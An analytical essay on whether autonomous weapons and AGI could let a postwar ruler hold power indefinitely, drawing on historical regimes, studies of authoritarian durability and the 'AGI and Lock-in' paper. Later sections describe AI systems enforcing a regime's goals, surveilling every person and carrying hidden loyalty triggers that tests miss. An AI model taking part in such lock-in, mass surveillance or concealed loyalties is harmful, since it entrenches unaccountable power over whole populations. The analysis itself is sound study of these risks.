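Autonomous weapons are much worse at policing, which requires questioning witnesses, searching apartments, arresting suspects without killing them, and deciding whether a neighbor's accusation is just a grudge. According to Goode, McGrath suggested setting aside 4.1 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants for police duties, or 164,000 in this country. The other numbers in the next table are guesses, meant only to illustrate the calculation.

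| Work | People under the old ratio | Share that machines take over | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding, checkpoints and patrols | 400,000 | 90% | 40,000 |
| Police work | 164,000 | 25% | 123,000 |
| Raids, prisons, intelligence, supply and administration | 236,000 | 50% | 118,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 65% | 281,000 |

If these guesses are right, the ruler still needs about seven people per 1,000 inhabitants, plus mechanics and programmers. But most of the 281,000 would not be frontline soldiers. A police clerk who goes on strike is much less dangerous to a regime than a tank battalion that changes sides, which can end it.

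A ruler could also police much less than an occupier who wants order. He might leave burglary, family disputes and even most murders to the locals, and attack only people who threatened him. He might then need only a very small force. But his rule would be closer to a protection racket than a state, and he would collect very little tax.

*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that in campaigns abroad, coercing people took more troops per inhabitant than winning their support. This has given occupiers a practical reason for restraint. Autonomous weapons would probably reduce the number of troops needed for coercion but not for persuasion, which would weaken that reason.

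### Surveillance

To attack only the people who threaten him, a ruler has to know who they are. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of just over 16 million. That is 17 per 1,000 inhabitants, close to the planning ratio for an occupation. Software can now do much of this work by transcribing calls, reading messages, recognizing faces and tracking phones. The ruler of a country of 40 million might use a data center in place of several hundred thousand employees and informers.

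Even very accurate software would flag many innocent people, because most people are not rebels. Suppose a country of 40 million has 40,000 rebels, and a program correctly flags 99 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 39,600 rebels and about 399,600 innocent people, so only 9 percent of the people on the list are rebels. Investigators could check the list, but then the ruler would need officers again. A ruler who sent drones after everyone on it would kill about ten innocent people for every rebel.

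Some rulers would accept killing loyal people along with rebels. But this could easily weaken their control, because people obey a violent government in the hope that obedience will keep them safe. If loyal people are as likely to be killed as rebels, they lose little by joining the revolt.

Information alone didn't save East Germany either. The Stasi knew about the demonstrations in Leipzig in October 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched on October 9, the armed security forces waiting for them did not fire. Within weeks the regime was collapsing. Autonomous weapons would make an order to fire easier to carry out, but someone would still have to give it, and the local leaders in Leipzig were unsure that Berlin wanted them to.

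A great war could also make it harder for a ruler to monitor the population. Mass surveillance needs electricity, working phone networks and up-to-date records, and people who have fled bombed cities may be living under other names. In a ruined country, informers might again be more useful than surveillance software.

### The ruler's economic need for people

Whether a ruler governs people at all depends partly on what he gets from them. Suppose each of the 40 million produces $5,000 a year and he takes 20 percent in taxes, or $40 billion. A force of 800,000 at $20,000 a head costs him $16 billion. If strikes and sabotage cut output in half, his taxes fall to $20 billion, which leaves only $4 billion after paying for the force. He would then have a strong reason to make concessions to get people back to work.

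With a partly automated force, the ruler employs 281,000 people and spends another $3 billion a year on machines, for a total of about $8.6 billion. Even with output cut in half, he keeps more than $11 billion, so he can afford to govern a resentful country for a long time. Concessions that restored full output would bring him another $20 billion, but he no longer depends on them. These figures are invented and leave out what he would spend on his supporters.

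A ruler who had automated mines and factories as well as autonomous weapons might hardly need taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument about states in general. Oil states are already a mild example, because a government funded by oil needs few taxpayers. But even oil states employ many people, and no country has an automated economy yet. One commenter on the rifleman essay made a similar point, that everything depends on how much human work it still takes to make and deploy the weapons.

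Right after a great war, a ruler would probably need people more than before. Factories would be in ruins, and survivors who could repair a power station would be especially valuable. But scarcity might not give workers more power. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, wages in England rose despite a law against it, and serfdom faded. In much of eastern Europe, landlords responded to the labor shortage by tying peasants to the land over the next few centuries. Workers gained where lords could not stop them from leaving, and autonomous weapons patrolling the roads could make leaving very hard.

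Forced labor works better for jobs that guards can easily check. They can see whether a man is digging, but they can't easily tell whether a software engineer is working badly on purpose, so a ruler who needed engineers would have to offer them something. He might buy off a few hundred thousand skilled people and coerce everyone else.

The remaining possibility, which the commenters saw as decisive, is a ruler willing to kill or expel a whole population. In the past, he needed thousands of soldiers to cooperate, but with autonomous weapons a small group would be enough. Losing workers would still deter a ruler who lived on taxes, but one with automated mines would lose very little. A great war might also have removed any foreign power that could punish him.

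## Regimes founded on victory in war

No ruler has won a great war with autonomous weapons, but several have won long wars with ordinary armies, held most of the weapons left in their part of the world, and tried to stop anyone else from rearming. The four regimes below lasted between 15 and 265 years.

| Victor | Who held the weapons afterward | Length of rule | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
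| Qin, China | The emperor's conscript armies and local arsenals | 221–206 BC, 15 years | A palace plot, then revolts |
| Augustus, Rome | Legions and a guard that he paid | 30 BC–AD 68 for his dynasty, 97 years | Governors rebelled and the guard deserted Nero |
| Tokugawa, Japan | The shogun and about 260 lords | 1603–1868, 265 years | Two domains rearmed with foreign rifles |
| Soviet Union, Eastern Europe | The Soviet army, and local armies under its influence | 1945–89, 44 years | Moscow stopped using force |

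### Qin China

The state of Qin conquered the last of its six rivals in 221 BC, and its king took the title of First Emperor. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, the emperor collected the empire's weapons in his capital and melted them down into bells and twelve huge statues. He tore down city walls, moved 120,000 rich families to the capital, and put his own officials in charge of the old kingdoms.

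When Qin Shi Huang, the first emperor of China, died in 210 BC, his chief minister and a eunuch named Zhao Gao, who kept his seals, hid the death. They forged an order telling his eldest son to kill himself. The son was on the northern frontier with the general Meng Tian, who commanded some 300,000 soldiers. Meng Tian urged him to ask for confirmation, but the son obeyed at once. The plotters imprisoned Meng Tian and put a weaker son on the throne without fighting a battle. An automated force that accepted any order with the right signature would be open to the same trick.

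The revolt began the next year with about 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post. Rain had delayed them, and their leaders told them the penalty for lateness was death. Legal texts from a Qin official's grave set only fines for late arrival at labor service, so the leaders or the historian may have exaggerated. A later writer said the rebels fought with sharpened sticks, but within weeks they had hundreds of chariots, which they must have taken from the towns they captured. In the southeast, a family of generals from one of the conquered kingdoms killed the governor and took over his troops.

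Qin could still fight. Its general Zhang Han armed convicts who had been building the emperor's tomb and crushed the first rebels within months. After a defeat in 207 BC, he feared that Zhao Gao would have him executed, so he surrendered with about 200,000 men.

Taking weapons from the public achieved little because the government still needed arsenals all over the country and had to arm the people it had conquered. A depot of drones that worked only with a key from the capital would be much less useful to rebels than a depot of spears.

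### Augustus and his guard

Octavian, later called Augustus, defeated Mark Antony in the last civil war of the Roman Republic and by 30 BC controlled both sides' armies, about 60 legions. He kept 28. By his own account he spent 860 million sesterces on land for his veterans, almost a million times a legionary's yearly pay. He could safely cut the army because no foreign state was likely to invade Italy.

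Augustus stationed most of the remaining legions near the frontiers, far from Rome and from one another, under commanders he chose himself. After 19 BC no general from outside his family celebrated a triumph, the victory parade that made commanders famous. In AD 6 he set up a treasury to pay discharge bonuses, so that soldiers would no longer look to their own general for a reward.

Augustus kept the Praetorian Guard, nine units of at least 500 men each, for his protection. He let only three units stay in Rome and spread the others among nearby towns, which made it harder for one officer to use the whole guard against him. His successor, Tiberius, allowed the guard's commander to bring it together in a single camp beside the city in about AD 23. In AD 41, officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula.

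The Senate discussed restoring the republic, but the guardsmen had already found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and made him emperor. He paid each of them 15,000 sesterces. In 193 the guard murdered another emperor and auctioned the throne. Constantine disbanded the guard in 312.

Augustus ruled until he died of natural causes at 75. His dynasty ended in AD 68, when governors in Gaul and Spain rebelled and the guard abandoned Nero. Four men then held the throne within about a year and a half, but the republic never came back. Roman armies kept replacing emperors but left one-man rule in place, so the guardianship dilemma endangered individual emperors while giving very little help to anyone who wanted to be free of them altogether.

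### Japan from the sword hunt to 1868

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had brought most of Japan under his control after more than a century of civil war, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. He said the metal would be used for nails and bolts in a temple hall, and that this would benefit the farmers in the next life. Warriors kept their weapons, but in 1591 he forbade them to become farmers or merchants. Hideyoshi came from a humble family and had risen through the army, a route these measures closed to others.

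The sword hunt was supposed to protect Hideyoshi's family, but he left the great lords armed. When he died in 1598, his heir was five years old. Tokugawa Ieyasu, one of the lords who had sworn to protect the boy, defeated a coalition of the others in 1600. He became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603 and destroyed Hideyoshi's heir in 1615, though the sword hunt's restrictions remained in force.

The Tokugawa shoguns also left the lords armed, but controlled them through rules, expense and hostages. Each lord could generally keep only one castle and needed permission to repair it. From 1635, lords had to spend every other year in Edo, the shogun's capital, at great expense, while their wives and heirs lived there permanently. The shoguns also restricted foreign trade to a few closely watched places, which made it hard for lords to find allies or buy weapons abroad.

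Farmers were only partly disarmed. The authorities licensed guns that many villages kept to scare boar away from the crops. In 1637 about 37,000 people, many of them Christian peasants, rebelled at Shimabara. The government sent more than 120,000 men, who besieged them for months and killed nearly all of them. Japan then had no major war for over two hundred years.

American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Two large domains, Satsuma and Choshu, began buying modern weapons. The shogunate tried to prevent sales to Choshu, so in 1865 Satsuma helped Choshu buy about 7,000 rifles from Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki. The shogun's invasion of Choshu failed the next year, and in 1868 the two domains overthrew his government. Ieyasu had let the ruling families of both domains survive after they were on the losing side in 1600.

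This regime lasted the longest of the four, though it never had a monopoly of weapons. It depended on its rivals being weaker, divided and cut off from foreign suppliers. A great war might cut off suppliers for a while, but one distant country that rebuilt its factories could sell weapons to a regime's rivals, as Glover did.

### Soviet control of Eastern Europe

The Soviet army occupied most of Eastern Europe by 1945. In Poland it disarmed the Home Army, the main underground force that had fought the Germans. In March 1945 Soviet officials invited sixteen Polish underground leaders to talks, arrested them and took them to Moscow for trial. Local communists gained control of the police, and by 1948 they had pushed aside their rivals in most of the region. During this period only the United States had atomic bombs.

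Moscow kept close control of the new governments' armies. From 1949 to 1956 Poland's defense minister was a Soviet marshal. These armies were unreliable against their own people. During the Hungarian revolt of 1956, some Hungarian soldiers joined the rebels and many stayed out of the fighting, so Soviet troops crushed the revolt. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died. In 1968 Soviet and allied troops occupied Czechoslovakia, whose leaders told their army not to resist.

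By 1988 more than half a million Soviet troops were stationed in Eastern Europe. That December Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 of them and said every country should be free to choose its own system. Poland's communists lost an election the following June, Hungary opened its border to Austria, and crowds forced out one government after another. Soviet troops in East Germany were still armed but stayed in their barracks. They did not have to refuse an order to attack because Gorbachev never gave one.

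Gorbachev wanted Western loans and lower military spending, and force would not have fixed economies that Moscow was already subsidizing. Autonomous weapons could have reduced Soviet military deaths in an invasion, but they would not have helped with either problem. A more ruthless leader with the same army might still have held on for years, so this case depended more than the other three on what one leader was willing to do.

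### How long revolutionary regimes last

Four famous cases can't show how long victors usually last. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) studied all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. In a social revolution, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the government by force, the old army collapses or withdraws, and the winners try to remake society.

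In the book chapter *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022), two members of the team, count 355 autocracies since 1900 in their main data. Their list of 20 revolutionary regimes includes two, in Finland and Hungary, that fell too quickly to enter those data. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71 percent survived at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others. If the risk were the same every year, about 1 percent of revolutionary regimes and 5 percent of the others would have collapsed each year. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15 years, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*.

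Levitsky and Way give three reasons why revolutionary regimes last. Revolutionaries attack powerful interests, which provokes a civil war or a foreign attack. If the regime survives, its leaders have learned from the danger to stick together, it has built a new army led by comrades from the struggle, and the fighting has destroyed the landowners, churches, parties and old officers who might have organized an opposition. Stalin, for example, could purge 90 percent of his top officers in 1937 and 1938 without facing a coup.

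Not all of the regimes fit this explanation. Martin Dimitrov points out in his review of their book, *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), that only six of the 20 had all three strengths: the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Albania and Angola. The regimes in Rwanda and Eritrea have lasted since the 1990s without a cohesive elite.

The evidence that revolutions produce bigger armies is also thin. Cuba's army grew from 5,000 to 300,000 soldiers, but Cuba seems to be an exception. Lachapelle and colleagues compared each of six revolutionary countries with an artificial twin, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match it before its revolution. Cuba ended up with about 13 more soldiers per 1,000 people than its twin, and Rwanda about two more. The armies of China, Iran, Cambodia and Nicaragua were no larger than those of their twins. Loyalty may therefore have mattered more than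 size. Revolutionary regimes were a little over half as likely as other autocracies to face a coup attempt in a given year, after adjustment for income, growth, population and oil.

Because there were so few revolutions, a handful of long-lived regimes could account for much of the result. The next table shows how the result changes when the researchers drop some of those regimes or add the two shortest-lived revolutionary regimes. A ratio of 0.35 means that a revolutionary regime was about a third as likely to collapse in a given year as another autocracy with similar income, growth, population and oil. The last column also adjusts for whether the regime was run by a party, an army, a monarch or one strongman. The ratios are calculated from the coefficients that Lachapelle and colleagues published.

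| Revolutionary regimes included | Risk ratio | After adjusting for type of regime |
|---|---|---|
| All but Mexico | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| All but the four longest-lived | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| All but the six longest-lived | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| All, plus Finland and Hungary | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Without the four longest-lived regimes, the ratio in the last column is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, the value that would mean no effect. But this is a very harsh test, because it drops only successes. The adjustment may also remove part of revolution's effect, since revolutions often create the strong parties that then keep a regime in power. The link between revolution and long rule looks real, though its size is uncertain.

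The study also applies to only some of the people who might hold autonomous weapons after a great war. A commander who built a new state in a ruined country could resemble a revolutionary, but a president who kept his wartime powers would not, because he already ran the state. The study also leaves out regimes that a foreign army installed. Dimitrov notes that it excludes 13 regimes under foreign control, including six in Eastern Europe that were also very durable. Those six lasted about four decades and fell within months of one another once Soviet support ended, so a foreign army seems to have been a good substitute for a revolution only while it was available.

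### Rebels who share power

Most rebels who win power do not attempt a social revolution. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine found that rebel regimes in Africa since independence were also unusually durable. Other African dictatorships were roughly four times as likely to lose power in any given year. If the yearly risks were, for example, 1.5 and 6 percent, then after 20 years 74 percent of the rebel regimes would still be in power, but only 29 percent of the others.

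Meng and Paine think these regimes last because their leaders share power with military commanders. In a long, hard war, a rebel leader has to let commanders make their own decisions because that helps win battles. By the time the rebels take the capital, the leader and commanders have worked together for years and have good reason to believe one another's promises. The leader can then give a commander control of the army with less fear of a coup, and the commander has less reason to strike first.

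If that is right, the African regimes are a poor model for a ruler who wants to keep every weapon under his own control, because they lasted under rulers who did not. Autonomous weapons might let such a ruler break his promises to his commanders. The commanders would know this and might move against him before the weapons were ready.

Winning a civil war doesn't always produce a strong government. Thaler (2025), in *When Rebels Win*, contrasts China and Rwanda, where the victors built capable states, with Libya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the state stayed weak. He attributes the difference to each group's founding ideas. Groups whose program included the wider population tried to govern the whole territory.

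### The selection problem

All of these studies look at groups that won. *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Wedgwood Young and Florea, 2025) collects estimates that rebels have won between a tenth and a third of civil wars since 1945. Groups that split or ran out of loyal fighters mostly lost, so they never formed regimes that could be studied. Victory may therefore reflect the cohesion that later keeps a regime in power rather than create it.

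An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose there are 1,000 rebel groups, of which 300 are cohesive. Cohesive groups win 30 percent of the time and divided ones 5 percent. That gives 90 cohesive winners and 35 divided ones, so 72 percent of the winners are cohesive, compared with 30 percent of all the groups. Now suppose that a cohesive group has an 80 percent chance of ruling for 30 years and a divided group a 20 percent chance, however they came to power. Then 63 percent of the winners would last 30 years. If the groups had received power by lottery, the figure would be 38 percent. The gap of 25 percentage points would come entirely from cohesive groups winning more often, since victory itself has no effect on how long a group rules in this example.

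Levitsky and Way answer a related objection, that some earlier condition might cause both revolution and long rule. They reply that revolutions happen where states are collapsing, often after a defeat in war, and that such conditions should weaken the next regime. This is a good answer about conditions in the country, but it doesn't address whether the movement that took power was already cohesive. In at least two of the cases they describe, much of the cohesion came later. The Bolsheviks were quarrelsome and loosely disciplined when they seized power, and Cuba's Communist Party did not exist until six years after Castro's victory.

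They also looked for revolutionary governments that had collapsed too soon to enter the data. Among 219 autocratic leaders who held power for at least a day but less than a year, they found only two such governments, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919. So the study probably omits few revolutionaries who won and then fell at once, though it can't include those who never won.

Wedgwood Young and Florea classify victories by how dangerous the defeated side remains, how much foreigners helped, and how divided the winners are. In one of their examples, François Bozizé took power in the Central African Republic in 2003 with help from Chad, and a coalition of rebel groups called Séléka drove him out ten years later. Séléka's leader lasted less than a year as president, partly because he could not control the groups that had put him there. The leader of a coalition whose commanders each brought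 their own drones to a great war could have much the same problem.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Disarming rivals could be easier for a ruler with autonomous weapons than it was for the First Emperor or Hideyoshi. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could use AI to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival force. The paper assumes the institution has AGI and the factories to produce loyal systems in huge numbers. A victor without these would have to watch rivals with old drones and human informers, and might miss a shipment of rifles.

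Having no strong foreign rival would also help the victor of a great war stay in power. Four of the 20 revolutionary regimes fell early to military defeat: those in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and Afghanistan under the Taliban in 2001. Foreign troops helped defeat all four. Some of these regimes might have survived if a great war had left no foreign army able to invade.

But Levitsky and Way also think that outside threats hold a ruling group together. Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau moderated their revolutions and so faced weaker enemies. Soldiers overthrew the government in Bolivia after 12 years and in Guinea-Bissau after 25, and Algeria had palace coups and a civil war. A victor with no enemies left to fear could face similar challenges from the people around him. In China and Vietnam, however, much of the fighting that built cohesion came before the communists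 took national power, so a hard enough war might hold a ruling group together even without later threats.

Of the factors that kept these regimes in power, loyalty among wartime comrades would matter least to a regime that used autonomous weapons. Soldiers who had shared years of danger trusted one another and their leaders, and Levitsky and Way think this made them more willing to fire on crowds for the regime. Autonomous weapons could fire on a crowd without that trust, but the ruler would still need to trust the few people who could give them orders or change their software. Zhao Gao, for example, had no army but could forge the emperor's order because he had access to the seals.

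After a war fought mostly by machines, the few people controlling the weapons might be officials and engineers who had spent the war in different bunkers. They would have had little chance to learn whether they could rely on one another, and any of them might be able to turn the whole force against the rest. A ruler could reduce this danger by keeping all the keys to the weapons himself, but the regime would then depend on him staying alive and in control.

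## How long an armed ruling group could last

If one person holds every key to an automated force, his regime may not outlive him. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a regime could avoid this by handing the work of ruling to AI systems that don't age. It argues that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, compared with the 265 years that the Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan.

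### A claim about what is feasible

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI exists and make three claims:

1. People could store detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AI systems that competently pursue those goals until an outside force stops them or the goals themselves call for an end.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

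They argue that all of this is feasible but say very little about how likely it is. They allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its builders couldn't later change. They are confident that an institution could store its goals and defend itself against outside threats, but less certain that AI systems would stay faithful to their original goals.

The victor of a great war might meet only one of the two conditions. With its enemies in ruins, it could hold most of the world's remaining economic and military power without anyone's agreement. But it could have a stock of drones without having AGI, and the war might have destroyed the chip plants and data centers that AGI needs.

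### Four reasons why governments have fallen

Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of instability in past states: foreign intervention, aging and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion.

Autonomous weapons would help a ruler most against rebellion, whether the army joined the rebels or fought them. But they would protect him only as long as the stock of weapons lasted, and he would still depend on mechanics, programmers and officials until AGI could do their jobs too.

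Foreign intervention is harder to rule out. The Nazi regime lasted 12 years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Drones protect a ruler from invasion only while he keeps pace with foreign rivals, who can build drones too. With AGI, a dominant state could produce enough loyal systems to watch everyone else and stop them from rearming.

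*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) adds that a regime could survive alongside its rivals if defending territory took far fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders that advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. Autonomous weapons might also favor defenders for a while, but there is little reason to expect the advantage to last while anyone is still inventing weapons.

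Inventions also change what people believe and how they organize themselves. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Autonomous weapons don't stop this process, and they go out of date themselves. AGI might end it by speeding up research until almost nothing important was left to discover. It might also put one institution so far ahead that no invention could help anyone else catch up. A ruler without AGI could still ban new technology, but this would be dangerous if people outside the ruler's control kept inventing.

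Finally, even if robot guards stop assassins, a ruler could still die of an age-related illness such as a stroke. AGI might speed up medicine enough to end aging, and AI systems don't age. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate his personality and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

### Caplan on succession

Totalitarian states try to remake their people and control nearly all of life. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that their main weakness is the death of the leader. Only military defeat removed Hitler, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were very secure even while they were starving millions of people to death, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Caplan concludes that these systems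 changed because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave laborers. Deng Xiaoping dropped much of Mao's program within a few years of Mao's death.

Caplan attributes the change of heart to comparison with freer countries. Senior officials were the most likely to see for themselves that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and this may keep future leaders loyal for a few generations. But an isolated country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind until its neighbors can remove its rulers at little risk.

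This dilemma would disappear if there were no free countries left. A worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate safely, because nobody would overtake it. So could a few totalitarian states that only had to keep up with one another, as in Orwell's novel *1984*.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He would lower this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 percent if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he thinks competition from other countries matters. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he called movement toward world government the great political danger.

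He expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all. He doubted that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subdue everyone else. He did not consider a great war, which might leave the rest of the world too weak to resist.

Autonomous weapons would not solve the succession problem Caplan describes, and they might make the choice of successor matter more. He argues that the Soviet Union collapsed largely because a reformer took charge, and that the party could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners. An automated force that obeyed the head of the party would have obeyed Mikhail Gorbachev, so the hard-liners who moved against him in August 1991 would have had no tanks to send into Moscow. If the founder left no clear heir, though, his deputies might fight over control of the weapons.

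Caplan argues that better surveillance wouldn't help much either, because the Soviet leaders after Stalin kept the country fearful by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. They needed to find the secret skeptics inside the party. He suggests that future regimes might look for such people with brain scans or genetic tests.

Caplan's argument applies less well to a small group that only wants power and money. Ordinary authoritarian rulers don't need their officials to believe in remaking humanity, and Caplan notes that their regimes have been quite durable. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived the death in 92 percent of cases.

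### Sandberg on rulers who don't age

The researcher Anders Sandberg used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects his chance of losing power, and then modeled the same rulers without aging. Their average time in power was something like 12 years or more with aging, and only four years longer without it. He described these results in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

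Sandberg's explanation is that something else usually removes dictators first. A new ruler has many enemies and is at high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his competitors, stays low for a while, and then slowly rises again, partly because he is aging. Most dictators who fall are overthrown by the powerful people around them.

Dictators are getting older, so aging may matter more than it used to. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical progress is only one of the explanations he examines.

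Caplan and Sandberg seem to disagree widely about how long a dictator who didn't age would stay in power. Caplan told the same podcast that if Stalin had found a way to stop aging, he would have an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia. Stalin died in 1953, so by 2018 he would have had to stay in power for another 65 years, which implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3 percent a year. Sandberg's ageless dictators last about 16 years on average. If their risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent, and fewer than 2 in 100 would last 65 years.

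Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, since much of the gap between them comes from considering different rulers. Sandberg's figure is an average over many rulers, most of whom never became secure, while Caplan is talking about Stalin, who had already killed or frightened everyone who might have replaced him. They also ask different questions. Sandberg measures how long one person holds office, and Caplan mostly cares about how long a system keeps its character.

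The four-year estimate is a poor guide to a ruler with autonomous weapons. It is small because colleagues who command soldiers usually remove a dictator before old age does. If autonomous weapons protected him from those colleagues, aging would become one of the main things that could still end his rule.

### What a yearly risk adds up to

If a ruling group has the same chance h of losing power every year, its chance of staying in power for t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. The median length of rule is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − h) years.

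| Yearly chance of removal | Median rule | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

The risks from different causes add up, so eliminating one of them may achieve little. Suppose a ruler starts with a 5 percent yearly risk of losing power, with an invented split of 2.5 points from insiders, 1 from revolts, 1 from aging and death, and 0.5 from foreign states.

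| What changes | Yearly risk | Median rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 13.5 years |
| Aging ends | 4% | 17 years |
| Autonomous weapons cut the risk from insiders and revolts by nine-tenths | 1.85% | 37 years |
| The same, and aging ends | 0.85% | 81 years |
| The same, and the risk from foreign states falls by nine-tenths | 0.4% | 173 years |

In this example, ending aging adds less than four years to an ordinary dictator's rule but 44 years to the rule of one with autonomous weapons. Even the last ruler in the table, who has almost every advantage, probably falls within two centuries. To rule for a thousand years or more, a group has to make every cause of removal rare at the same time. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that a regime would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, and that no totalitarian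 state has come close.

Averages can also hide a few very secure rulers. Suppose there are 100 regimes, of which 98 have a 6 percent risk of falling each year and two have a 0.1 percent risk. The typical regime would fall within about 11 years. After a century, about two regimes would remain, and each survivor would have about a 90 percent chance of being one of the secure ones. After a great war, the typical warlord might therefore matter much less in the long run than the rare one who became safe from every kind of threat.

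### How machines might keep a regime's goals fixed

Finnveden and colleagues explain how an institution with AGI could reduce all these risks at once. First, it would have to preserve its goals. Written laws leave gaps because nobody can ask the people who wrote them about cases they never imagined. The institution could instead store an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, and consult it about each new case. With copies in many places, the system would survive any local disaster, and digital error correction could keep the copies identical.

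The institution would next have to make its working systems follow those goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably with advanced AI, but Finnveden and colleagues think the problem would be easier for a dominant institution. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability and use slow, expensive checks, since no competitor would be rushing it.

Systems that keep learning while in use might still drift away from their original goals. The institution could reset them often, or have fresh copies of the original supervise them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with new copies. Several systems could vote on important decisions, though voting would not help if one persuasive argument changed all of them in the same way. The institution could forbid its systems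 to consider such arguments and, as a last resort, halt philosophy and technical progress altogether.

Tests could still miss a hidden loyalty if the testers could not produce the signal that triggers it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever something unprecedented appears, and tools for reading a system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within if it wanted to.

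The institution would also have to prevent disruption from outside. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could darken the sky for years, but machines running on nuclear power or stored energy could survive this. People are a bigger problem. In the extreme case, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight chips that together probably had about as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour.

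At that price, watching 40 million people around the clock would cost $3.5 trillion a year. The imaginary country used earlier to estimate an occupation force produces only $200 billion a year. The price would have to fall a hundredfold, bringing the total to $35 billion, before the ruler could cover it with the country's $40 billion in taxes. At the rates of decline that Finnveden and colleagues cite, this would take between 8 and 26 years, but only if somebody kept making better chips. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution mainly has to stop people from building powerful weapons or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about hacking, which could do more damage in a world that relied on one centralized system.

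A ruler with autonomous weapons and no AGI could copy only small parts of this. He could store his drones' software in several places and reload the original version if he suspected tampering. But software that recognizes trucks can't interpret his wishes after his death, choose an honest official or notice that a deputy is plotting.

### Ten years at a time

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime trying to last a million years could start by making itself secure for a few decades and use that time to develop better methods. Its leaders wouldn't have to do all the work at once, or even decide at the start what they wanted to preserve.

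In MacAskill's example of "lock-in escape velocity", a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. If each term kept doubling, seven terms would add up to 1,270 years.

The chance of failure matters as much as the length of each term. If a regime had a 10 percent chance of falling in every term, it would have a 48 percent chance of completing seven terms and a 17 percent chance of completing 17, which would take more than a million years. It would almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of failure instead halved with each term, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. So longer terms alone are not enough for a regime to last indefinitely, and it also has to become safer from one term to the next.

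The most important way autonomous weapons could lead to lock-in is probably by keeping a ruler in power until AGI arrives. The weapons may protect him for only a few years, but he could use that time to take a factory, disarm his neighbors and bring the surviving AI researchers under his control. If AGI arrived while he was still in power, he might never need the original drones again. If the war had destroyed the chip industry, he would have to stay in power much longer before AGI arrived, perhaps for decades.

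MacAskill's concept of "persistent path-dependence" includes more than lock-in. It covers effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's future, and that predictably make that future better or worse. A regime could have such effects without lasting long. For example, a ruler who fell after 30 years might already have decided which country built AGI first, or what values its designers gave it.

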